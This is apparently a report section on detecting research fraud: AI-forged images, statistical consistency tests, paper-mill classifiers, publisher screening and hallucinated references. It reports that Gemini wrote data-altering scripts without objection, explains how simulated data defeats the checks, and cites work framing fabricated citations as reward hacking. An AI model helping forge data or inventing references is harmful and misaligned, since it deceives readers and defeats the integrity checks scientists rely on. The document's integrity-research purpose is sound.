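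Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether researchers could spot forged images that reverse a result. They took 52 published images, either blots or photographs of tumours, and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 in ordinary language to keep the background and change the trend. This took five to ten attempts on average, and they kept only the successes. Then 24 researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers, judged the 52 fakes and the 52 originals. On average, they labelled 38.5% of the fakes and 38.5% of the originals as fake, so their judgments did not distinguish between the two.

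Scientists did little better with microscope pictures. A German and Australian team showed 250 scientists real and AI-made images of nanomaterials. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports their accuracy as 40–51% and calls this random chance. Participants could also answer "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter, a Hamburg research cluster to which one of the team belongs, so 50% isn't quite the right baseline for guessing. Still, this accuracy is too low for an integrity check to rely on.

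Software has a mixed record of detecting AI-generated images. Gosselin (2025, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*) tested three free detectors on blots from ChatGPT-4. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026, *GAN-Blot*) built a generator that draws blots with user-specified bands and tested six detectors on its output. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *SciFigDetect*) tested nine detectors on diagrams and experimental figures from Google's and OpenAI's image models.

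| Test | Detectors | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gosselin | Hive Moderation | 19% | 13% |
| Gosselin | Illuminarty | 71% | 58% |
| Gosselin | Is It AI | 96% | 46% |
| Shao and colleagues | Six, mostly for natural images | 0–31% | 0–34% |
| Hu and colleagues | Nine, mostly for natural images | 0.2–15% | 0–11% |

Most of the detectors that rarely flagged genuine blots also flagged almost no fakes. Effort, one of the six that Shao and colleagues tested, flagged 18–19% of the fake blots and 29–34% of the genuine ones, so a flag from it was, if anything, slight evidence that the blot was genuine. Genuine blots can have faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges, which might suggest a fake in an ordinary photograph.

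An editor could not rely on Is It AI, although it looks best in the table. If 100 of every 1,000 blots were AI-made, the tool would flag about 96 of them and about 410 of the 900 genuine ones, so four flags in five would be false. If only five in 1,000 were AI-made, about 99 flags in 100 would be false.

Detectors also have to be updated as image generators change. A common measure of a detector is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image, where guessing scores 0.5. The detector Is It AI scored 0.90 on Gosselin's blots but 0.73 on the newer images that Luo and colleagues used, where the best tool reached 0.79. The two sets contained different images, so the newer generator may not explain the whole drop. When Hu and colleagues trained a detector called Effort on figures from one generator, it correctly classified 97.6% of that generator's figures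 but only 28.4% of a second generator's.

Publishers mostly use specialist tools rather than free ones, but the specialist tools also have trouble detecting AI-made images. When Rossner ran Proofig, a rival to Imagetwin, on the nanomaterials team's own article, it missed the AI-made pictures. Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, then ran it and it flagged one figure. He told Chemistry World that the company tunes the program to avoid false accusations, which lets some fakes through. Shao and colleagues report that neither Proofig nor Imagetwin could reliably tell their generated blots from real ones.

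### Numbers that no data could produce

Some forgers make up a study's summary statistics without making up the underlying data. The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) can catch them with simple arithmetic. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, illustrate it with a fictional study in which 28 students rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the reported average is 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 answers has an average that rounds to 5.19.

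With 28 people, an average reported to two decimal places can have only about 28 of the 100 possible endings, so a made-up average has roughly a 72% chance of failing the GRIM test. The test gets weaker as the group grows, and with 100 or more people per group it can't catch a made-up average at this precision, because every ending is possible.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and received enough to check nine. All nine articles contained real errors, mostly with mundane causes, such as a spreadsheet formula that took in the wrong cells or participants who had skipped a question. In one case Brown and Heathers had also misread how the authors calculated a score. Authors who share their data are probably more honest than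 those who don't, so these nine cases may not tell us much about the other twelve.

Papers usually print a test statistic, which software calculates from the data and which can help to distinguish a typing error from fabrication. If an author types an average of 5.36 as 5.63, the statistic will not match the printed averages, because the software used the correct value. If an impossible average reproduces the printed statistic exactly, the author may have typed invented averages into an online calculator.

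Other tests use the same kind of redundancy. GRIMMER extends GRIM to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread, as scrutiny's manual page *GRIMMER* explains. The program statcheck recalculates p-values, the probabilities that decide whether a result counts as significant. In a line such as "t(86) = 2.31, p = .02", the first two numbers determine the third, so a reader can tell if p is wrong. In 2016 statcheck's developers reported running it on about 30,000 psychology articles, and it found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Half of those had at least one mismatch, and about one in eight had a mismatch that could change whether a result was significant. Mistakes that common are poor evidence of fraud, and a legitimate one-sided test can also look like an error.

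In a randomized clinical trial, the groups should differ at the outset only by chance in characteristics such as age and weight. Across many comparisons of these characteristics, the p-values should spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. If nearly all of them are above 0.9, the groups are too alike, possibly because someone made up the table of baseline data. But correlated measurements, rounding and deliberate balancing of the groups can also distort the spread.

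The British anaesthetist John Carlisle applied this method to thousands of published trials in 2017. It raised doubts about PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The trial's investigators then discovered that one site had assigned whole clinics to a diet instead of individual patients, which was a real fault but did not involve fabricated data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper and published a corrected analysis.

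A forger can defeat all these tests by simulating the data first. If software draws 28 answers and calculates their average, the average will always be possible. If it assigns invented patients to groups at random, the baseline table will look right. An LLM can write the necessary code. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports that Google's Gemini wrote reusable scripts for altering diffraction data and smoothing battery test curves within minutes, without raising any ethical objection. GRIM should still work against careless use of AI, because an LLM that writes a results paragraph without running an analysis is inventing averages much as a lazy human forger would.

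### Wording and other leftovers

Before LLMs, an easy way to get copied text past a plagiarism checker was to run it through software that replaced words with synonyms. The software didn't recognise technical terms, so it changed those too. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected examples, including "profound neural organization" for deep neural network, "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise.

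A phrase like this shows that nobody who knew the field read the sentence properly, including the reviewers, but it doesn't show that the results are false. Cabanac and colleagues suspected translation tools as well as rewriting tools, so an honest author with weak English might produce one. "Enormous information" can also be ordinary English, and *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicted that the Problematic Paper Screener, an automatic tool, would flag the article merely for quoting such phrases. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024), the best automatic method found 87% of the phrases, but only 61% of what it flagged really was tortured, so someone who knows the subject still has to check the results.

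LLMs have largely removed the need for synonym software. They can reword a passage while keeping "deep neural network" intact, and NHANES papers rewritten this way got through a plagiarism checker. Tortured phrases are therefore most useful for checking older papers, and their absence from a new one means very little. Careless use of LLMs leaves other signs, such as references to works that don't exist.

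Specialists can also check some of a paper's details by looking them up. Steven Zielske, who reported the SNHG1 paper, went through some 150 papers on that molecule and cancer and thought most looked fake. According to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, some listed primers, the short pieces of DNA that pick out a gene, that were "just gibberish" or matched a different gene. With the wrong primer, the experiment could not have worked as described. But a copying error can also put a wrong sequence in a paper, and Aquarius and colleagues cite research that found incorrect sequences in up to 56% of articles. An LLM with access to a gene database can also look up the right primer.

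Some clues come from the journal rather than the author. The phrases that Cabanac and colleagues searched for turned up most often in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 108 days for volumes from early 2020 to 25 days a year later. One group of 30 papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day. Better writing can't hide this, because the dates come from the journal's records. But the dates are evidence of how the journal handled the papers, and an overloaded editor processing a special issue could produce a similar pattern.

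### When the forger is careful

Duplicated images, impossible averages and tortured phrases expose careless forgers, but generative AI makes these mistakes easy to avoid. Fabricating everything that should lie behind a figure is harder.

Carlisle's work at the journal *Anaesthesia* suggests how much the underlying data can reveal. He checked 526 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. Among trials for which he had only summary figures, he judged that 2% contained false data, compared with 44% among those for which he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. The editors did not request spreadsheets at random, so part of this gap reflects whom they asked. Even with a large allowance for that, Carlisle used the spreadsheets to find a lot of false data that a reader of the paper would never have noticed.

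AI can invent spreadsheets as well. In 2023 eye specialists in Italy had GPT-4 make up a trial comparing two operations. Two statisticians who inspected the data for *Nature* noticed that many patients' names didn't fit their recorded sex, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that eyesight before the operation bore no relation to eyesight afterwards. Real data contain many such relationships, and a forger has to think of them all. But someone with a current model could have it run the statisticians' checks and adjust the data until they passed.

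Files straight from an instrument are better evidence than a spreadsheet. Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped originals, such as the full blot and time-stamped photographs, and to have staff check for missing metadata. They also want reviewers to focus less on how an image looks and more on whether the biology makes sense, for example whether a band sits at the right molecular weight. The nanomaterials team wants papers to include the instrument's raw files, which are much harder to fake than a picture in a PDF. Rossner would also have institutions store the data where nobody can change or delete them. This seems the more important safeguard, because a file that an author sends only after an editor asks could have been created after the request.

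None of this would catch someone who ran the instrument on the wrong sample. Catching that requires repeating the experiment, as Zielske and Cackowski did with SNHG1. ASM's journals asked for new experiments in three of their 12 hardest cases, but the papers' own authors did them. Matthew Faria, one of the nanomaterials team, suggests publishing independent replications alongside high-impact papers, though funding for them is hard to find. Rossner thinks a near-guarantee of publication might persuade other laboratories to do the work, but concedes that this may not hold for less prominent journals. Bik's survey found duplicated images somewhat more often in journals with low impact factors.

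## Screening thousands of papers: tools and error rates

Publishers put out 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, up from 4.4 million in 2020, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report by STM, a trade association of scientific publishers. People can't compare the blots or recalculate the averages in that many papers, so they use screening tools to flag the ones they should read. The tools mostly look for resemblances to papers already known to be bad. A tool can miss a bad paper or flag a sound one, and the number of false flags largely determines how much people have to read.

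### Searching for known phrases

The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website built by Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches the literature every day for a list of tortured phrases and posts the matching papers. Anyone can read a listed paper and post an assessment on PubPeer. If a reader notices another strange phrase, the team adds it to the list, and the next search finds more papers. The list had 276 phrases in Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022), *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, and about 4,000 two years later. The site also lists papers written by SCIgen, a joke program that generates nonsense computer-science articles.

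The list itself can contain mistakes. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) at first treated one of the terms "civil war" and "internal war" as a garbled version of the other, though both are genuine.

Reading the matches is the slow part of screening. When Cabanac and colleagues described the screener, users had judged 744 of its 2,088 suspect papers to be problematic, and no one had yet assessed the other 1,344. According to *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), only 60 people had written the PubPeer comments on flagged papers up to October 2021. By 2025 the screener had found tortured phrases in 18,582 documents.

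The flags are also useful when counted across many papers. Swart and Cabanac (2024), in *Year after year*, counted papers with at least five tortured phrases in conference proceedings and found 172 conference series that had published such papers in two or more editions. One series had accepted 82 such papers over six years. A count that high reveals a good deal about how the conference reviews papers, even if nobody settles what each author did.

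### How many flags are right

Suppose a tool catches 90% of fake papers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. As with the blot detectors, how far an editor can trust its flags depends on how many fakes journals receive. Publishers estimate that about 2% of submissions to most journals are fake. At that rate, 200 of every 10,000 submissions would be fake, and the tool would flag 180 of them. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 sound papers, so only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, would be right.

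If one submission in seven were fake, the same tool would look much better:

| Share of fakes among 10,000 papers | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Sound papers flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| One in seven | 1,286 | 143 | 429 | 75% |

A flag is more trustworthy at a journal that paper mills have targeted than at one they have left alone, even if both journals use the same software.

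When fakes are rare, making the tool more sensitive barely raises the share of its flags that are correct. If 2% of papers were fake and the tool caught all of them, with the same false-positive rate, 29% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged only 1% of sound papers, 65% of its flags would be correct.

The share of papers a tool flags is therefore not the share that are fake. When 2% of submissions are fake, the tool flags 6.7%, more than three times as many.

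Publishers usually run several tools on each manuscript, and the reliability of their decisions depends heavily on how they combine the results. If two tools with these error rates made their mistakes independently, and the editor acted only when both flagged a paper, 87% of the double flags would be right at the 2% rate. If a publisher ran 20 such tools and treated any single flag as suspicious, it would suspect about 64% of its sound papers. Real tools don't make independent mistakes, since many look for similar things, so both figures are probably lower in practice.

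### A tenth of cancer papers

In January 2026 the *BMJ* published the largest screen of this kind in cancer research, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained the language model BERT to distinguish paper mill papers from genuine ones. They expected mills to write from templates that would be detectable even in titles and abstracts. The model scores each sentence separately and averages the scores.

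The team used 2,202 retracted cancer papers, tagged as mill products in Retraction Watch's database, as examples of mill papers. Genuine papers are harder to identify because nobody can certify that an ordinary paper is sound, so the team chose 2,202 that seemed very unlikely to come from a mill. A third came from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, and another third from *Cell* and three other prestigious journals. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and 5% were papers from Chinese institutions in the same four journals.

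The team then tested the model on 551 papers that were not used in training. It caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. On a second set, with mill papers from lists that image sleuths had compiled, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 1%. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong gene sequences or cell lines, although the model had no information about those errors. This is decent evidence that it detects more than the habits of one set of retracted papers, but honest laboratories make such errors too.

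Scancar and colleagues ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The yearly share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top 10% of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to act against paper mills, that PubMed, the database they used, may not yet list all recent papers, or that mills may have changed their templates after generative AI arrived. If the templates changed, the screen would be missing more fakes each year, and the decline would look like progress. The low share before 2010 is also uncertain, since most of the training papers date from 2013 to 2023 and the model may not recognise older templates.

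Scancar and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of cancer papers come from mills, about 70% of the 261,245 flagged papers do. The share of cancer papers from mills can also be estimated from the flag rate. If the model wrongly flags 4% of sound papers, about 7% of cancer papers come from mills and roughly six flags in ten are correct. If it wrongly flags only 1%, about 10% come from mills and nine flags in ten are correct.

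Both calculations assume that the model flags ordinary sound papers at the same rate as the sound papers in the test. This assumption is the study's weakest point. An honest but routine paper from a provincial hospital on a long noncoding RNA in stomach cancer looks much more like a paper mill's output than like an article in *Cell*, and the test contained few such papers. The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be well above 4%.

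This matters most for China, because the model flagged 36% of cancer papers whose first author worked there, compared with 2% of American ones. Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance that the model doesn't simply react to Chinese authors' English, because 90% of the mill papers it missed were Chinese. But Chinese papers made up 47% of all the test papers, and half the test papers were controls, mostly from Nordic institutions and prestigious journals. So about nine in ten of the mill papers in the test were probably Chinese, and one would expect a similar share of the misses to be. The misses therefore don't settle whether the model reacts to the English, and the test had too few ordinary Chinese papers to show how often the model wrongly flags them.

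Even a correct match doesn't establish fraud. A mill may have copied its template from a genuine paper, or an honest author may have imitated the style of published papers without knowing where they came from. The training labels are also uncertain, because Retraction Watch's staff assigned the "paper mill" tag based on their reading of each retraction notice. The team also can't see which features of the text the model relies on, so an accused author would have nothing specific to answer. Scancar and colleagues say they are not accusing anyone.

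Nissen, Parrish and colleagues (2026) were less careful with the result, writing in *Shining the Spotlight*, a newsletter article for medical publication professionals, that 10% of cancer publications "could be fabricated".

Three journals at a major publisher now use the model on incoming cancer manuscripts. Staff examine flagged manuscripts more closely with other tools and reject them only if they find a serious integrity problem. They don't tell authors about a flag, so that paper mills can't learn to avoid it, but this also means honest authors can't contest it.

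### What publishers check together

A journal can't tell on its own whether someone has sent the same manuscript to other journals. STM launched the STM Integrity Hub in 2022 to fix this.

A participating journal's submission system automatically sends each manuscript's details to the Hub, which compares them with other manuscripts under review. *Duplicate Submissions*, a page of staff instructions from Rockefeller University Press (RUP), describes what happens after a match. Both publishers receive an alert showing how similar the abstracts and author lists are. RUP staff put the manuscript on hold and contact the other publisher. If both journals are still considering it, RUP withdraws it and tells the author why. If the other journal had already rejected it but the Hub never received notice of the rejection, the alert was a false positive and the review continues. Staff can also mark a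 manuscript as a suspected paper mill product, but the other publisher sees only that RUP confirmed the duplicate.

*The Research Integrity Hub* (2024), by Joris van Rossum, who runs the project, reported that just over 1% of some 20,000 manuscripts a month were duplicates. A reader replied that an author might abandon a journal after harsh reviews and submit elsewhere while the first editor still expected a revision. The Hub would report a duplicate, although the author had only misunderstood whether the first journal was still considering the paper.

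Integrity staff at different publishers also share a watch list of fake email addresses and web domains. The reader wanted anyone on such a list to be told and given a chance to object, which seems reasonable because many publishers consult the same list. Other software checks relationships between real people. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) describes a tool that found over 10,000 papers that broke journal rules because their editors had worked with the authors.

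The Hub also passes manuscripts to outside tools, including Clear Skies' Papermill Alarm, which rates a paper red, orange or green by its similarity to known mill papers, according to the trade news service Knowledgespeak. Each publisher chooses its tools and makes its own decisions. But if fifty publishers use the same few tools, a tool that wrongly flags a sound paper at one journal may flag it again at the next, and the editor there may take the second flag as confirmation.

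### What publishers say screening achieves

Publishers report very different rejection figures, and nearly all of them count something different:

| Source of the figure | Manuscripts stopped | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STM Integrity Hub, June 2026 | About 1,000 of 200,000 a month (0.5%) | Suspected mill submissions |
| Wiley, pilot at more than 270 journals | 600–1,000 of 10,000 a month (6–10%) | Rejections before peer review |
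| Frontiers, as told to Horizons | About 40,000 a year (over a quarter) | Rejections by its integrity unit |
| Frontiers' website | About 32% | Integrity and quality checks together |

The Hub's figure is the least informative. STM (2025) reported about 1,000 interceptions a month in September 2025, when the Hub screened 125,000 manuscripts for 35 publishers. STM (2026) reports the same number for 200,000 manuscripts and more than 50 publishers, but its source line is still dated September 2025. Either the share of manuscripts stopped fell by more than a third, or nobody updated the number. AIP Publishing, a Hub member, says the figure is based on estimates from the participating publishers.

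At Wiley, the tools flagged 10–13% of submissions, according to Retraction Watch's *Up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of Wiley journals flagged*. If every rejection resulted from a flag, editors rejected between about half and nearly all of the flagged submissions.

An earlier copy of Frontiers' website gave the share of manuscripts blocked before peer review as 45%, and a later copy gave it as 32%. The drop is weak evidence about fraud, because a publisher's rate can change when it receives different papers, adopts a new rule (such as the one on simple open-data studies) or changes its software settings.

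All these numbers come from the publishers, which have a commercial interest in appearing strict. Outsiders can't check how many of the rejected papers were fake. Publishers could find out, for instance by having independent specialists examine a random sample of rejected manuscripts with the authors' data. A January 2026 report on publishers' practices, commissioned by STM and based on interviews with 18 people at 13 organisations, calls false positives an area for further development but gives no rate.

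### LLMs as error checkers

Van Rossum conceded in 2024 that screening papers for resemblance to earlier fakes works badly on new kinds of fakes, such as data made up by AI. An LLM can instead read the whole paper and look for inconsistencies, such as a table that doesn't match the text or a formula that doesn't follow from the one before.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the known ones. The 6.1% figure probably understates the model's precision, because the test counted a report as wrong even if it pointed to a real mistake that nobody had noticed.

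In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most were minor. At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average number of mistakes it found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

The two studies used different models and set different tasks. Son and colleagues asked for the particular error that had undermined a paper, whereas Bianchi and colleagues accepted any objective mistake, and a paper contains many more of those. A checker can be right about most of what it reports and still miss the one error that matters. *AI for Scientific Integrity* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reprints the abstract of a review that judged such tools not yet reliable enough for academic assessment. Models have improved considerably since, so the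 2025 rates are better read as a lower bound on current performance.

Machine checking can probably keep pace with machine writing, since the cost of reading a paper with an LLM falls along with the cost of writing one, but people are still the bottleneck. Springer Nature received over 3.1 million submissions in 2025, according to its website, compared with 2.3 million the year before. If the Hub ran an LLM checker on its 200,000 manuscripts a month and the checker reported five mistakes in each, editors would receive a million reports a month. They couldn't sort through that many, and about 170,000 of the reports would be wrong at the accuracy Bianchi and colleagues measured.

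The obvious remedy is to send authors the reports before submission and require them to address each one. Authors know their own study, so they can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. This would probably make honest papers better, but it would also show paper mills what to fix. An LLM checker can't be kept secret the way a mill classifier can, because anyone can ask a model to find the errors in a manuscript.

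Error checking would do little about the mass-produced NHANES papers, because their fault shows only when someone compares many of them. The Hub is better placed than any single journal to make that comparison, but it deletes each manuscript from its comparison set as soon as an editor accepts or rejects it.

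## Finding unchecked AI output: hallucinated references and AI-text detectors

Most mistakes that an LLM checker reports need a specialist to confirm them, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists. A hallucinated reference is also good evidence that the authors left at least one line of their manuscript unchecked, since nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist.

### Why LLMs invent references

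An LLM without a search tool writes references the way it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely given its training data. The likeliest text for a famous paper is usually the real reference. For an obscure one, the model may have learned only general patterns, such as who works on the topic and which journals publish on it, and it fills in the rest with plausible text.

Topic familiarity seems to affect how often a model invents references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Most of the invented references came with a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper online, and 64% of those codes led to real papers on unrelated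 subjects.

Training may add to the problem. Developers tune models on judgments of which answers are better, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented reference looks as convincing as a real one to a judge who doesn't check it. On this account, models learn to cite something rather than nothing. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic documents and found more invalid references when the citation instructions were stricter. That fits the training explanation, but a model that has to supply more references may also run out of real ones to cite.

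Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% cited a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references. The test is probably harder than finding references in ordinary writing, because 50 of the published passages contained a fabricated reference, and no real paper may fit some of them.

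Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list right only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists usually had the correct first author and invented co-authors. These errors are easy to miss because the title leads to a real paper. They resemble the wrong first names that led the National Academies to pause their own report.

### How a reference checker works

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) first uses a small LLM to pick out each reference's title, authors, venue and year. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches and scores how well each part agrees. If the reference has a DOI or another identifier, a checker can also test whether the identifier leads to the same paper.

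Titles rarely match letter for letter, so checkers allow for small differences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) scored the similarity of two titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title, and subtracting the result from 1. It accepted scores of 0.9 or more. An 80-character title with four wrong characters would score 0.95 and pass, while one with ten would score 0.875 and be flagged.

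A flag can be wrong because the software misread the PDF or because the index contains errors. The index also may not cover a book, a government report or a journal in another language. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references from computing-education papers where the authors listed in the reference didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the reference in the PDF was correct and the mistake was in the publisher's stored copy of it. A person therefore has to confirm each flag, usually by searching for the title and opening the results.

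Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which had something wrong with them:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
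| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools caught almost all the hallucinated references but also flagged about half of the genuine ones. In a sound paper with 40 references, they would flag around 20. The test was small, with all the references taken from three documents, and HalRef may have done poorly because it expects papers in one conference's layout. Even so, an editor couldn't reject a paper based on these flags.

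Papers with several flagged references are much more likely to contain a hallucinated one than papers with a single flag. Sakai and colleagues extracted about 742,000 references from papers at three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), and their software flagged 4,104 of them in 2,950 papers. They then searched for the flagged works by hand. They found hallucinated references in 5% of the papers with one flag and in 77% of the 77 papers with four or more, presumably because the software seldom misreads four references in the same PDF. An editor who followed up only papers with four or more flags would still miss most of those with hallucinated references, since two-thirds of them had just one or two flags.

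### How many papers contain them

The most widely reported count comes from a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the test of 26 models. They took 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical literature. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that links a reference to its record in the main biomedical index.

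CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. The software retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper. Filters removed harmless discrepancies, and the software searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found nothing, the team counted the reference as fabricated. If the work existed but had a different identifier, they counted it as an ordinary error.

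Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate had reached one in 458, and among the papers from early 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), from Topaz's own school, gives 4,046.

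Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, the team checked 30 references and found that 18 were fabricated. Each was attributed to real urologists and fit the paper's topic. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and guideline writers rely on reviews. By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

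The letter doesn't establish who or what made up the references. The steep rise began in mid-2024, about when one would expect papers written with ChatGPT to start appearing, since journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. But the team also saw signs of paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

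Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods, and that this matters more than usual because the team used AI in the checking. The team tested the system on 500 records and put its precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it called fabricated really were. At that precision, roughly 360 of the 4,046 would be false alarms. Spread evenly over the whole period, they would amount to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, too few to explain the rise in the measured rate from 4 to 57 per 10,000.

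Undercounting is a bigger concern. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed. The audit did not check the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and a nonexistent work has no identifier of its own. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch argued that publishers' matching software probably gave the fabricated references in the audit their identifiers by linking them to the nearest real paper. The reader also searched reference lists for works by both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and found more than 300 suspicious articles, including a materials-science paper with at least nine apparent hallucinations that the audit could not have covered.

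*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of references that LLMs hallucinated, without deciding which individual references are fake. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central. Some references have never had a match, because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, and their share was stable until late 2022. The researchers treated that share as the normal error rate and attributed only the rise above it to LLMs. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.3% had none afterwards, they would estimate that 0.3% were hallucinated.

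By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were hallucinated, along with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932 hallucinated references.

Both groups studied PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' rate is about 20 times the *Lancet* letter's. Their 0.27% is 27 in every 10,000 references. The letter gives 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, which is about 1.3 in every 10,000 references, as the papers had about 39 verified references each. The identifier requirement probably explains much of the gap, because it excludes from the letter's count the references where one would most expect to find fakes. The true rate is therefore probably nearer to Zhao and colleagues' figure. That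 figure may still be somewhat high, because their method attributes to LLMs anything that made references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of very recent preprints that the indexes hadn't yet picked up.

Rates at computer-science conferences are even higher, at least when measured as the share of papers affected. Sakai and colleagues found hallucinated references in 20 papers from the 2024 conferences and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, they were in 3.7% of papers.

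| Study | Where | What the researchers counted | Most recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lancet* letter | Open-access biomedical papers | References with a PubMed identifier, found in no index | 1 paper in 277 (0.36%), early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | Rise in unmatched titles since 2022 | 0.21–1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | References to conference papers or arXiv preprints, checked by hand | 2.59% of papers, 2025 |
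| Denny and colleagues | Main US computing-education conference | References with provably false details, checked by hand | 2.3% of papers, 2026 |

Computer scientists took up LLMs early, and Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in fields where more of the writing looked AI-assisted. Sakai and colleagues' figure is also a minimum, since they checked only references that mentioned one of a few venues. Organisers of these conferences have started checking for hallucinated references themselves. According to Badalova and Mayr, final checks for ACL 2026 found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

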